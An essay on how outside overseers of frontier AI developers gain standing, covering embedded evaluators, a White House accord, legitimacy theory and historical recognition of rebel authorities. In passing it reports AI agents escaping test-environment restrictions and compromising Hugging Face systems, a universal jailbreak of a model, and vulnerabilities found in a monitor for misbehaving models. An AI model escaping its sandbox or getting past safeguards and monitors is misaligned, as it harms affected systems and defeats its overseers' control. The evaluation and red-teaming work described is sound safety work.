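# How outside bodies gain the standing to oversee frontier AI developers that do not accept them

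## Who oversees frontier AI developers now, and at whose invitation

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). The outside bodies that examine what these companies do include nonprofit laboratories that test models, government institutes, state attorneys general, and academics and campaigners who work from whatever information they can find. Some companies have also set up boards or trusts to oversee themselves. Most examination that involves seeing unreleased models or talking to staff happens because a developer agreed to it, and the developer can withdraw that agreement.

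Oversight means examining what a developer does, judging it against a standard, and being able to attach some consequence to the judgement. Many bodies examine and judge developers but can impose little consequence. How well they can examine a developer depends on their access, which is what they can see of its models, documents, staff and decisions. A few have a mandate, meaning legal authority to oversee developers whether or not they agree.

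A body has standing when others treat its judgements as ones the developer must answer. It gains standing through recognition, the acts and settled practices by which others treat it as entitled to its role. This recognition need not come from the developer. The groups whose recognition matters to an overseer are its audiences, and they can include legislators, courts, customers, experts and the general public. Legitimacy is a related idea with two senses. A body is legitimate in the descriptive sense if a relevant group believes it has the right to do what it does, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Philosophers disagree about what would confer the right. A body can be legitimate in either sense without the other; for example, the public might widely trust a board that doesn't deserve it.

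Overseers of frontier developers differ most in where their position comes from, because whoever granted the position can usually take it away.

### Boards that companies create

The best-documented case of a company creating its own overseer comes from social media. Meta's Oversight Board is a panel of about twenty experts who review the company's decisions to leave up or take down posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta launched it in 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and amid accusations that the company's carelessness had contributed to the massacre of Rohingya people in Myanmar. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Board, said that it came out of "utter crisis" and not idealism. The legal scholar Kate Klonick added that people at TikTok and other platforms had considered creating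 their own boards but dropped the idea because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was.

Under governing documents that Meta wrote, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, while its policy recommendations only require a reply. Yoshino and Lemos, both Board members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. These are the Board's own figures. Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every ruling, including an order to remove a speech by Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, although Meta disagreed that the speech incited violence and Hun Sen might have expelled Facebook from the country. Yoshino thinks the recommendations have mattered more than the rulings, since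 many rulings corrected mistakes that Meta had little wish to defend. This is encouraging for overseers who cannot compel anyone, though Meta had promised in advance to answer the Board's recommendations.

The Board's weak points are its funding and appointments. A founding member acknowledges in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first members, though the Board now does its own recruiting, and that Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The member maintains that this has not compromised the Board's independence. That may be right, but dependence on a single funder is an obvious way for an overseer to be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those it oversees.

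AI developers have built internal bodies with different powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors to the company's board, and those directors now hold a majority. On paper, this gives the Trust much more power than the Oversight Board ever had. Yoshino and Lemos object that the Trust's governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders retain poorly understood powers to override the Trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions.

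### Evaluators inside the building

Until recently, an invited evaluator typically got a model shortly before release and had little time to test it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed his company to giving evaluators the same access. These promises came after OpenAI's agents escaped the restrictions on their test environment that summer and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

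Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential material, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic softened its position within days.

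Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the long quotations from OpenAI's announcement in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

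| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow scope; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
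| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, within that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
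| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI's arrangements exclude much more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's staff must bring the company in before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. She pointed out that outsiders discover blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.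 thezvi grants that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, but notes that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

Funding arrangements also vary. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

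Still, invited outsiders get evidence they could hardly get otherwise. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models, and found new vulnerabilities in it. Invited reviewers can also publish criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic was free to disregard the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an outsider at most of the laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

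METR's terms at Anthropic differed from every evaluator's terms at OpenAI. The two chief executives had made what sounded like the same pledge, but each company then decided what the pledge meant, and no evaluator could hold either of them to the original words.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the same idea acquired a presidential signature. Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now prefers for AI. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that they endorsed:

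- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, no certification process and no agency to supervise compliance. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Several signatories had already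 promised outside evaluation.

The change was more on the government's side. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration had distrusted the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". By signing, the president recognised external auditing as something a responsible developer does, and the text states that "it may make sense to codify" the steps in law later. He did not recognise any particular auditor, so the companies still choose their own.

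The signatories later agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. On 3 December they committed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by that same day. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

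ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already cited the accord as a reason for its November assessments. That may be the accord's most practical effect so far. Companies can cite it to explain what they do, and critics can quote the public commitment back to them. But the accord requires less than employee-level access, so a company can say it kept its word without granting that access.

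### Government testers without compulsory powers

Government institutes also rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The main ones in the US and Britain are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI says it was among the first companies to enter into agreements with both, and calls those agreements voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 only asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models before wider release. An earlier draft had a much longer review window, and by July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

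The British institute's work on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, illustrates how a government tester under such terms can have skill, official status and a serious finding but no mandate to insist on a second test. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public therefore had only the company's word that the released version was safe.

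### Legal powers, and outsiders nobody invited

Some public bodies can oversee developers without their consent, at least on particular matters. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an inquiry into AI laboratories generally. When OpenAI sought to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change. OpenAI needed their permission, so its opinion of their technical competence hardly mattered. Most of these powers come from general consumer, competition and charity law, and statutes written for frontier developers are only beginning to add to them.

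Finally, an uninvited overseer claims to oversee a developer without the developer's agreement and usually without legal power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring, now tracks how the company treats those 20 concessions. For Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, researchers graded the company on what it discloses. They had to work from published documents and could record little about how OpenAI acquires its training data except that the methods were "unclearly stated". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, sends developers questionnaires. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the outside groups that had tested its o3 model, while another respondent preferred not to identify its testers.

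Developers did not appoint these groups and so cannot dismiss them, but they can leave the questionnaire blank. METR has six people at Anthropic with desks, laptops and access to internal systems, but all of this depends on Anthropic's continued agreement. An uninvited body that wanted similar access, and wanted its judgements to have consequences, would need some source of leverage other than the developer's consent. It might gather evidence that the company did not volunteer, or find a sponsor, an outside actor that lends an overseer money, reputation, protection or bargaining power. It might win over the public, or a gatekeeper, who controls something the developer needs, such as sales, insurance, capital or computing power. Or it might obtain a mandate from a legislature or a court. Each of these has worked for some overseer against an unwilling industry. Which of them, alone or together,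 can replace the consent of a frontier developer?

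## What makes an authority legitimate when those it governs reject it

Insurers, courts or public anger might force a developer to answer an outsider's questions, but that would not show that the outsider had any right to ask them. A developer that resists can object that nobody appointed the outsider. Political theorists and sociologists have addressed the same objection to states, international organisations and private standard-setters. Their answers conflict, and a hypothetical case helps show where.

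Suppose a dozen former accident investigators and machine-learning researchers set up an Incident Panel, funded by a charitable foundation. The Panel investigates failures of frontier models using court filings, interviews with former employees and its own tests of released models. It publishes its findings and gives the developer thirty days to answer in writing. No statute mentions it. Most people who have heard of the Panel trust it, and two insurers consult its reports before setting premiums, but every frontier developer calls it self-appointed and ignores it.

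### Whose belief counts

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose work is the starting point for much of this literature, treated legitimacy in the descriptive sense. On his account, power is legitimate when the people in the relationship believe it is rightful. They may believe this because of tradition, a leader's charisma, or their acceptance of a set of rules and the offices those rules create.

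Weber's account doesn't clearly settle whether the Panel is legitimate, because the people concerned disagree. If only the beliefs of those under its power count, it has no legitimacy. The legal scholar Julia Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, draws on Weber but counts the beliefs of more people. She considers a regulator legitimate when people see it as having a right to govern, and she includes both those it tries to govern and those on whose behalf it claims to act. By that measure, the Panel has legitimacy among the people it claims to act for but not among those it tries to govern.

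In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) set three conditions for legitimacy. Power must conform to established rules, shared beliefs must justify those rules, and people must express their consent. He called a breach of the rules illegitimacy, a lack of support from shared beliefs a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent delegitimation. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* points out that the consent condition requires observers to look at what people do as well as what they think.

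The Panel's legal standing is odd because publishing breaks no law, but no law gives the Panel its role. A finding based on a document that an employee leaked in breach of contract would bring it closer to illegitimacy. The Panel does better on shared beliefs, because the executives who signed the White House accord endorsed independent external auditing. They agree with the Panel that outsiders should check developers, but disagree about who picks the outsider. The Panel fails on consent, though "delegitimation" is the wrong word for this because the developers never gave consent that they could withdraw. Even a hostile written reply from a developer would resemble consent, which may be a reason for its lawyers to recommend silence.

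Another sociologist, Mark Suchman, sorted legitimacy by people's reasons for granting it. As Black explains his scheme, legitimacy is pragmatic when people think a body serves their interests, moral when they think its aims or procedures are right, and cognitive when they take it for granted and can hardly imagine doing without it. Pragmatic legitimacy is the easiest to lose and cognitive the hardest. One body can have different kinds of legitimacy with different audiences. Benjamin Cashore found that suppliers accept forest certification for commercial reasons and consumers for moral ones.

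The Panel's insurers grant it pragmatic legitimacy, and they would stop supporting it if its findings stopped predicting claims. Its public support is mostly moral and would probably survive a few mistakes. Nobody yet takes the Panel for granted the way investors take financial auditors for granted. Suchman's scheme also shows how the developers' united opposition might end. A developer with a good safety record could start to welcome reports that embarrass its rivals, without conceding that the Panel has a right to issue them.

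Suchman counts support based on self-interest as a form of legitimacy, but the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane disagree. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they point out that one can always ask whether an institution that serves one's interests is legitimate, so the two cannot be the same thing. They add that the difference matters in practice because interests shift with circumstances, and support based on moral reasons may last longer.

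### Audiences that want different things

Black studied regulators that have no legal mandate, such as the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules companies in many countries follow. A statutory regulator can fall back on the law when people resent it, but a regulator without a mandate has to persuade people to change their behaviour when they have no obligation to listen. It therefore needs their active support, not just their tolerance.

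That support depends on the role a body plays. Black observes that people may accept a campaigning organisation as a lobbyist but reject it as a regulator. She cites the argument that ICANN, which manages internet domain names, is a legitimate technical coordinator but has no good claim to make wider policy, because its decision-making is closed and few people take part. The Panel could face the same problem. People who like it as a critic may think differently once its reports cost companies money, and a poll that measured only trust in the Panel would not show this.

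Different audiences also make demands that no regulator can meet at once. Regulated companies usually want a regulator's governing body to be made up of technical experts or their own representatives, while campaigners and governments want broader membership. If the Panel gave the developers two seats, they might listen to it more, but people who trusted it because developers had no seats might stop trusting it. Black calls this a legitimacy dilemma. ICANN repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to different critics and, in the view of the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes.

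A regulator can respond to these demands by choosing which audience to satisfy, trying to change what an audience expects, or cultivating an audience that did not previously care. It can also borrow credibility from a better-established body, but it has to give something up in return. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce those standards. Neither institution would accept its blacklists of countries that did not comply, so it had to stop publishing them.

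Black suggests that a regulator is more likely to refuse an audience's demand when it does not depend on that audience, when the audience cannot coerce it, when few others share the demand, and when giving way would restrict the regulator's freedom or have uncertain results. She offers this as a hypothesis and says that researchers had hardly studied the matter. If she is right, the Panel will find developers hard to ignore, even though they are hostile, because they hold the information it wants and can afford to sue. It will find it easiest to ignore the people in whose name it acts, the members of the public who would suffer from an AI accident but have no organisation or money.

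Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, found that private bodies in social and environmental regulation are expected to be much more democratic and deliberative than state-led bodies. He attributes this to the field's prevailing norms and the communities whose acceptance a body needs. An outside body overseeing AI developers may therefore face different expectations, since many of the people whose acceptance it needs are engineers.

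### Authority or influence

The question of why people accept a body is related to the question of what they defer to when they do. The political scientists Avant, Finnemore and Sell distinguish five bases of authority in *Who governs the globe?*, and the Panel has a fair claim to two of them.

| Basis | What others defer to | The Panel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | An office in an established organisation | Very weak: the organisation is new |
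| Delegated | Powers on loan from another authority, such as a state | None |
| Expert | Specialised knowledge | Strong on accidents, weaker on unreleased models that it cannot see |
| Principled | Service to widely accepted values | Strong, unless its foundation has an obvious stake in the outcome |
| Capacity-based | A reputation for getting things done | Little, until one of its reports changes something |

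Pinto (2013), reviewing the book, objected that these are sources of influence, not authority, and that they reach much less far than the authority of states. Krisch, in *Structure of Postnational Authority*, argues by contrast that much real authority in world politics is "liquid", meaning informal and changeable. Bernstein says a body has no authority in any meaningful sense if people decide afresh each time whether to go along with it. By this test, an insurer that reads the Panel's report and makes up its own mind is only open to influence, while one whose contracts tie the premium to the Panel's finding has accepted its authority. The Panel could therefore hold authority over insurers while having only influence, or less, over developers.

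The political scientist Jessica Green reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Summarising her book for The Regulatory Review, she distinguishes delegated private authority, which states grant, from entrepreneurial private authority, in which private actors write rules and then get others to adopt them. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, she found that states delegated to private actors throughout the period, but only to a limited extent and under careful control. States delegate when the powerful ones agree and a strong central institution can supervise the private agents. Entrepreneurial authority tends to appear when powerful states disagree and no such institution exists.

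Her example of the entrepreneurial kind is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which two nonprofits created while governments argued about emissions trading. It became the standard way for companies to measure emissions. This is encouraging for the Panel, but a company has far more reason to refuse a public announcement that it failed, which is what the Panel issues, than a method for measuring itself, which is what the Protocol provided.

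In both of Green's types, the private body secures the consent of those who adopt its rules. By this definition the Panel has no authority over developers, because none has adopted its rules. But Green counts pressure as one way of getting rules adopted. Walmart, for example, drops suppliers that fail to meet its sustainability standards, which cover more than two hundred products. If insurers refused to cover any developer that ignored the Panel, and a developer gave in, Green could say that it had consented. Buchanan and Keohane would disagree, because they hold that consent confers legitimacy only when it is substantially voluntary. They doubt that small democracies join the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would hurt them so much. A developer can therefore be under the Panel's authority in Green's sense without having agreed to it voluntarily.

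### The argument from consent

Developers can make this an objection of principle. Much liberal political thought holds that nobody has natural authority over anyone else, and that one party gains it over another only by agreement or through shared institutions. A developer can believe this and still accept regulation by a legislature, which answers to voters, while rejecting oversight by the Panel, which answers to a foundation. If competence and good intentions gave the Panel a right to judge, any number of rival bodies would have the same right, including some with worse intentions, and developers would have to answer to all of them.

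Buchanan and Keohane examined the same argument as it applies to international institutions, where states give or refuse consent. They reject the view that an institution is legitimate if and only if states agreed to it. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. They give more weight to the consent of democracies and presume an institution illegitimate without it, but they allow exceptions. For example, an institution that exists to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one opposed it.

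That example applies only partly to AI. The war in it is assumed to be unjust, whereas developers deny wrongdoing, and the Panel wants to find out whether they are right. Still, the companies most in need of restraint have the most to gain from refusing it, so at least some bodies must be able to restrain them legitimately without their agreement. A company also has a weaker objection than a democracy would, because overriding it does not override a people's right to govern itself. But these points do not give the Panel a right to judge. They make the consent of democratic states matter instead of the developer's, and no democratic state has consented to the Panel either. There is a similar shift in whose consent matters when foreign governments recognise a rebel movement over the protests of the government it is fighting.

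The demand for consent is also awkward for the developers. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that they already govern, because the rules they build into their models affect what people everywhere can say, find out and obtain. They do this without any recognisable public authorisation. Even if users consent by accepting the terms of service, people who never use the product do not.

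The usual reply to the consent argument is that if power over someone requires that person's agreement, then a developer needs the agreement of the strangers it exposes to the risk of a serious accident. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, count outsiders affected by a company's products among its "public stakeholders" and argue that they need ways to contest its decisions. If oversight required the developer's consent, the developer could veto any check made on behalf of the people it puts at risk.

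The reply is a good one, but the risk to millions of people does not authorise any particular body to act for them. A patients' group that wants faster medical research could claim to act for many of the same people as the Panel, and demand the opposite. Schleifer (2015), in *Creating Legitimacy for Private Rules*, reports the criticism that campaigning organisations often pursue their own values and do not necessarily represent the public. It is also unclear who the public is for general-purpose AI because, as Cohen and Suzor note, the boundary moves as new uses and effects appear. They add that people who take part in consultations often lack any mandate from those who are absent. Even if everyone at risk could be identified, someone would still have to decide how much say each person should have. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, observes that under the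 philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, it is wrong to make law by equal votes when the voters have unequal stakes.

How much damage this does depends on what the Panel is trying to do. Like a newspaper, it can investigate and publish without anyone's authorisation. If an insurer raises a premium because of a report, the insurer is exercising its own freedom to set prices, and the developer can look for another insurer if there is one. The Panel needs authorisation when it claims that a developer has a duty to answer it, or that it speaks for the people at risk. Neither the Panel's expertise nor those people's exposure to the risk provides that authorisation. Buchanan and Keohane similarly think that many independent groups outside government do the monitoring best, while legislatures are better at imposing sanctions.

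### How an unwanted overseer could earn the right

Buchanan and Keohane also propose a positive standard for when an institution has the right to rule. It must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and those subject to the rules must have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even where they have not judged a particular rule to be good. Besides the continuing consent of democracies, they look for an institution that does not persist in serious injustice, provides benefits people could not otherwise get, and broadly follows its stated goals and procedures. They treat these as criteria that strengthen an institution's claim the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them, not as strict requirements.

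The criteria were meant for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which are much larger than the Panel, but they are still usable. Benefit is the hardest for the Panel to meet, because it is measured against feasible alternatives. METR's staff inside Anthropic can see far more than any outsider, so the Panel adds little where METR can look and publish freely. It adds more where invited evaluators may not publish, as with Transluce's work on OpenAI's internal-only models. The Panel can more easily control its own conduct. If it promises developers thirty days to reply and then publishes after ten, it damages its claim to legitimacy more than an honest mistake would.

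Outsiders will struggle to judge most of this, so Buchanan and Keohane use openness as a substitute. A buyer who isn't allowed to have a mechanic inspect a used car assumes that something is wrong with it, and people may reasonably assume the same of an institution that keeps withholding the information needed to assess it. The Panel would have to publish its methods, funders and errors, and let critics dispute both its findings and whom it answers to. The same reasoning could apply to developers that refuse access, although even a careful company has some reason to refuse if it has trade secrets to protect.

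Bernstein warns that meeting a philosopher's standard of legitimacy does not make people accept an authority. Abiri starts from the same problem and treats legitimacy as recognition by an audience, which good performance does not guarantee. An overseer could therefore be right about every model it examined and still have no standing. Abiri proposes three principles, integration, familiarity and contestation, for the rules that govern AI systems. They need some adjustment to apply to an overseer.

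Integration means leaving the rules to institutions that a society already accepts as entitled to make them, such as a legislature, an agency or a professional body with public duties. The Panel cannot become one, but it can stop writing its own standards and judge developers against statutes or, failing that, their own published commitments. This partly answers the objection that nobody authorised the Panel. It would still have appointed itself, but any statute it applied would come from people the public had authorised.

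Abiri uses "familiarity" to mean that people can find the rules, understand the reasons given for decisions and predict what will happen next. He recommends plain-language rulebooks, stable categories, public logs of changes and explanations in forms that the local public already trusts. The Panel might, for example, lay out a report like an air accident investigation. Some of his evidence for such measures comes from research in which the bare forms of legality, without rights or independent courts, made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents. Signs of fair procedure had a larger effect than these legal forms. An overseer can therefore gain acceptance by looking orderly, whether or not it deserves to be accepted.

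Contestation is a partial safeguard against that. It requires impartial reviewers to re-examine a decision, with access to the whole record, published deadlines and the power to put things right. Abiri had in mind people challenging the decisions of AI companies and public agencies. Here the company would challenge the Panel, and a developer might well decline, since using the appeal process would look like accepting the Panel's role. The Panel could let insurers, researchers or members of the public appeal as well, so that its findings could be examined even if developers refused to take part. It would also have to lose some appeals, because Abiri regards appeals that never change an outcome as mere ceremony.

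## How rival authorities won or lost recognition in history

When a rebel council or breakaway region claims authority, the government it defies usually calls it self-appointed, much as the developers describe the Incident Panel. Other governments then have to decide which of the two to deal with, and their choice can determine whether the claimant survives. States have argued for centuries about when it is proper to recognise a newcomer over the incumbent's objections, and in practice they have done so early, late or not at all.

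### What recognition does in law

International lawyers have two doctrines about when a new state exists. Under the constitutive doctrine, it exists only once other states recognize it. Under the declaratory doctrine, it exists once it meets certain factual conditions, and recognition only acknowledges this. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states, lists the conditions as a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. It adds that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition.

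Both doctrines have problems. The constitutive doctrine leaves open how many states must recognise a claimant, and a claimant recognised by half the world would be a state only to that half. The declaratory doctrine fits badly with places like Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991 and built its own government and currency. For more than three decades no member of the United Nations recognised it, and it lacked most of the benefits of statehood.

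A similar disagreement arises when two parties claim to govern the same country. Under the traditional test of effective control, outsiders should deal with whoever runs the country and seems likely to keep running it. William Howard Taft, then chief justice of the United States, applied this test in 1923 as arbitrator between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fallen two years later, and several governments, including Britain's, had refused to recognise him. Taft held that Tinoco's regime had still been the government because it had controlled the country. He gave the refusals little weight because they had more to do with how Tinoco took power than with whether he held it.

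The opposite mistake is premature recognition, which means recognising a claimant while the incumbent is still seriously contesting control. Lawyers have generally treated it as unlawful interference in the incumbent's affairs. When France made treaties with the rebellious American colonies in 1778, Britain took it as a hostile act, and the two countries were soon at war. The rule against premature recognition denies claimants outside help when they need it most.

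An overseer's standing is closer to the constitutive model, because it depends on how others treat the body's judgements. Its competence is closer to the declaratory model, because the Panel can be good at investigating accidents whether or not anyone agrees that it is.

### Whom strong states recognise

In *Friends in High Places*, the political scientist Bridget Coggins (2011) found that external politics had important effects on which secessionist movements became states, and that other scholars had underrated these effects. Earlier explanations had looked only at conditions inside the country. Coggins drew on data on secessionist movements and great-power recognition from 1931 to 2000 to test whether foreign leaders used recognition to advance their own interests. She also examined movements in the former Yugoslavia and Soviet Union in detail.

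Coggins (2017) reports in *How Do States Respond to Secession?* that about two-thirds of the movements that demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually got it. Outsiders did not usually require a movement to have full control before recognizing it. Some movements defeated their governments on the battlefield, but more won through a mixture of internal violence, diplomacy and persuasion, short of full-scale war.

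Outsiders were readier to recognise a territory that was already an organised unit within one country, such as Texas, than a loosely defined region such as the west coast. But the interests of other states usually mattered more than such features of the claimant, and better explained the timing of recognition. Governments favoured a new state if it would weaken an enemy or strengthen a friend, and held back if they had separatists of their own. When the strongest states agreed, their position was decisive, and the local struggle settled the matter only when they could not agree. Arguments about justice also mattered, but mainly because the leaders of powerful countries thought they should.

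The two-thirds figure does not measure a movement's chances against a government that never gives in, because in most of the successful cases the home government had permitted independence by the time other states recognised it. Foreign pressure may have produced some of those concessions. Strong states may also have sometimes backed movements they already expected to win, which would make recognition look more powerful than it was.

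An incumbent's approval was not always enough to win recognition. Coggins mentions the "homelands" that South Africa declared independent under apartheid, which no other country recognised. South Africa had plainly created them for its own purposes. People outside an AI company can likewise refuse to recognise an oversight board that the company set up itself.

The test for recognition seems to be simpler in wars over who governs an existing state. *High Stakes and Low Bars* (2018) covers the 61 such wars that began between 1945 and 2014. Outside governments generally recognised whoever held the capital city, without waiting for a military victory. Holding the capital did not predict who would win, and fighting often continued for years afterwards. Combatants appear to have understood that holding the capital brought recognition and fought for it accordingly. In most of the wars where rebels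 contested the capital, the fighting damaged more than half of the city's infrastructure, displaced most of its civilians, or did both.

Busy outsiders will probably judge an overseer by some equally crude sign. If insurers took only evaluators with staff inside the company seriously, METR would qualify, the Panel would not, and developers would be choosing who qualified. The Panel would be better served by a sign it could earn on its own, such as a record of correct findings.

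### How rebels seek recognition

Many rebel groups in civil wars since 1950 have opened offices in foreign capitals, met heads of state and lobbied international organisations. Huang (2016), in *Rebel Diplomacy in Civil War*, found that the groups most likely to do this are those that want to secede and those that want political backing at home. Military weakness does not explain their diplomacy. For secessionists, diplomacy brings international legitimacy, which increases their support among their own people.

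Schlichte and Schneckener's *Armed Groups and the Politics of Legitimacy* agrees that foreign recognition can make rebel leaders look like accepted representatives, but it presents the benefit at home as less certain. Foreign backers usually expect moderation in return, which can drive followers towards a more radical rival, and opponents can accuse the leaders of working for a foreign power. Leaders' reputations abroad may also have little to do with their reputations at home. In Liberia, Charles Taylor had a considerable following when he won the 1997 election, while Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who later became president, had backing abroad well before she had much influence in Liberian politics.

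Schlichte and Schneckener apply Weber's idea of legitimacy to rebel groups and distinguish it from support. Villagers may feed rebels out of fear, and people under occupation may conceal their real sympathies. A young group can rely heavily on rhetoric, such as stories of old heroes, present grievances or a brutal enemy. Over time, people judge it more by what it does, including whether it provides protection, food, medical care and some form of justice. This can cause problems for a successful group, because expectations rise while its resources may not.

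They assume that local legitimacy still matters most, whereas Coggins puts the great powers first. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because joining the community of states is different from holding power at home. An overseer likewise needs some people to rely on its findings and others to impose consequences on developers that ignore them, and these may not be the same people. Historical claimants with only one of these kinds of backing fared very differently.

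### Claimants who started with their own people

Rome's tribunes of the plebs won recognition without a foreign sponsor. According to Livy, writing more than four centuries later, the plebeians, the citizens outside the patrician aristocracy, walked out of the city in 494 BC during a debt crisis. They camped on a nearby hill, leaving Rome without much of its army. The patricians got them back by agreeing that they could have their own officers, the tribunes. Modern historians doubt many of the details, but the broad outline is that a group the rulers depended on withdrew its cooperation until the rulers gave way.

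The plebeians were therefore the first to recognise the tribunes, and swore to kill anyone who harmed one. In return, a tribune could step between a citizen and a magistrate who was about to punish him. Tribunes later gained the power to veto official acts more generally. They also called assemblies of the plebs and put proposals to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who include the veto in a list of fifty older mechanisms of control, understate what the tribunes became by saying they could stop things but not run them.

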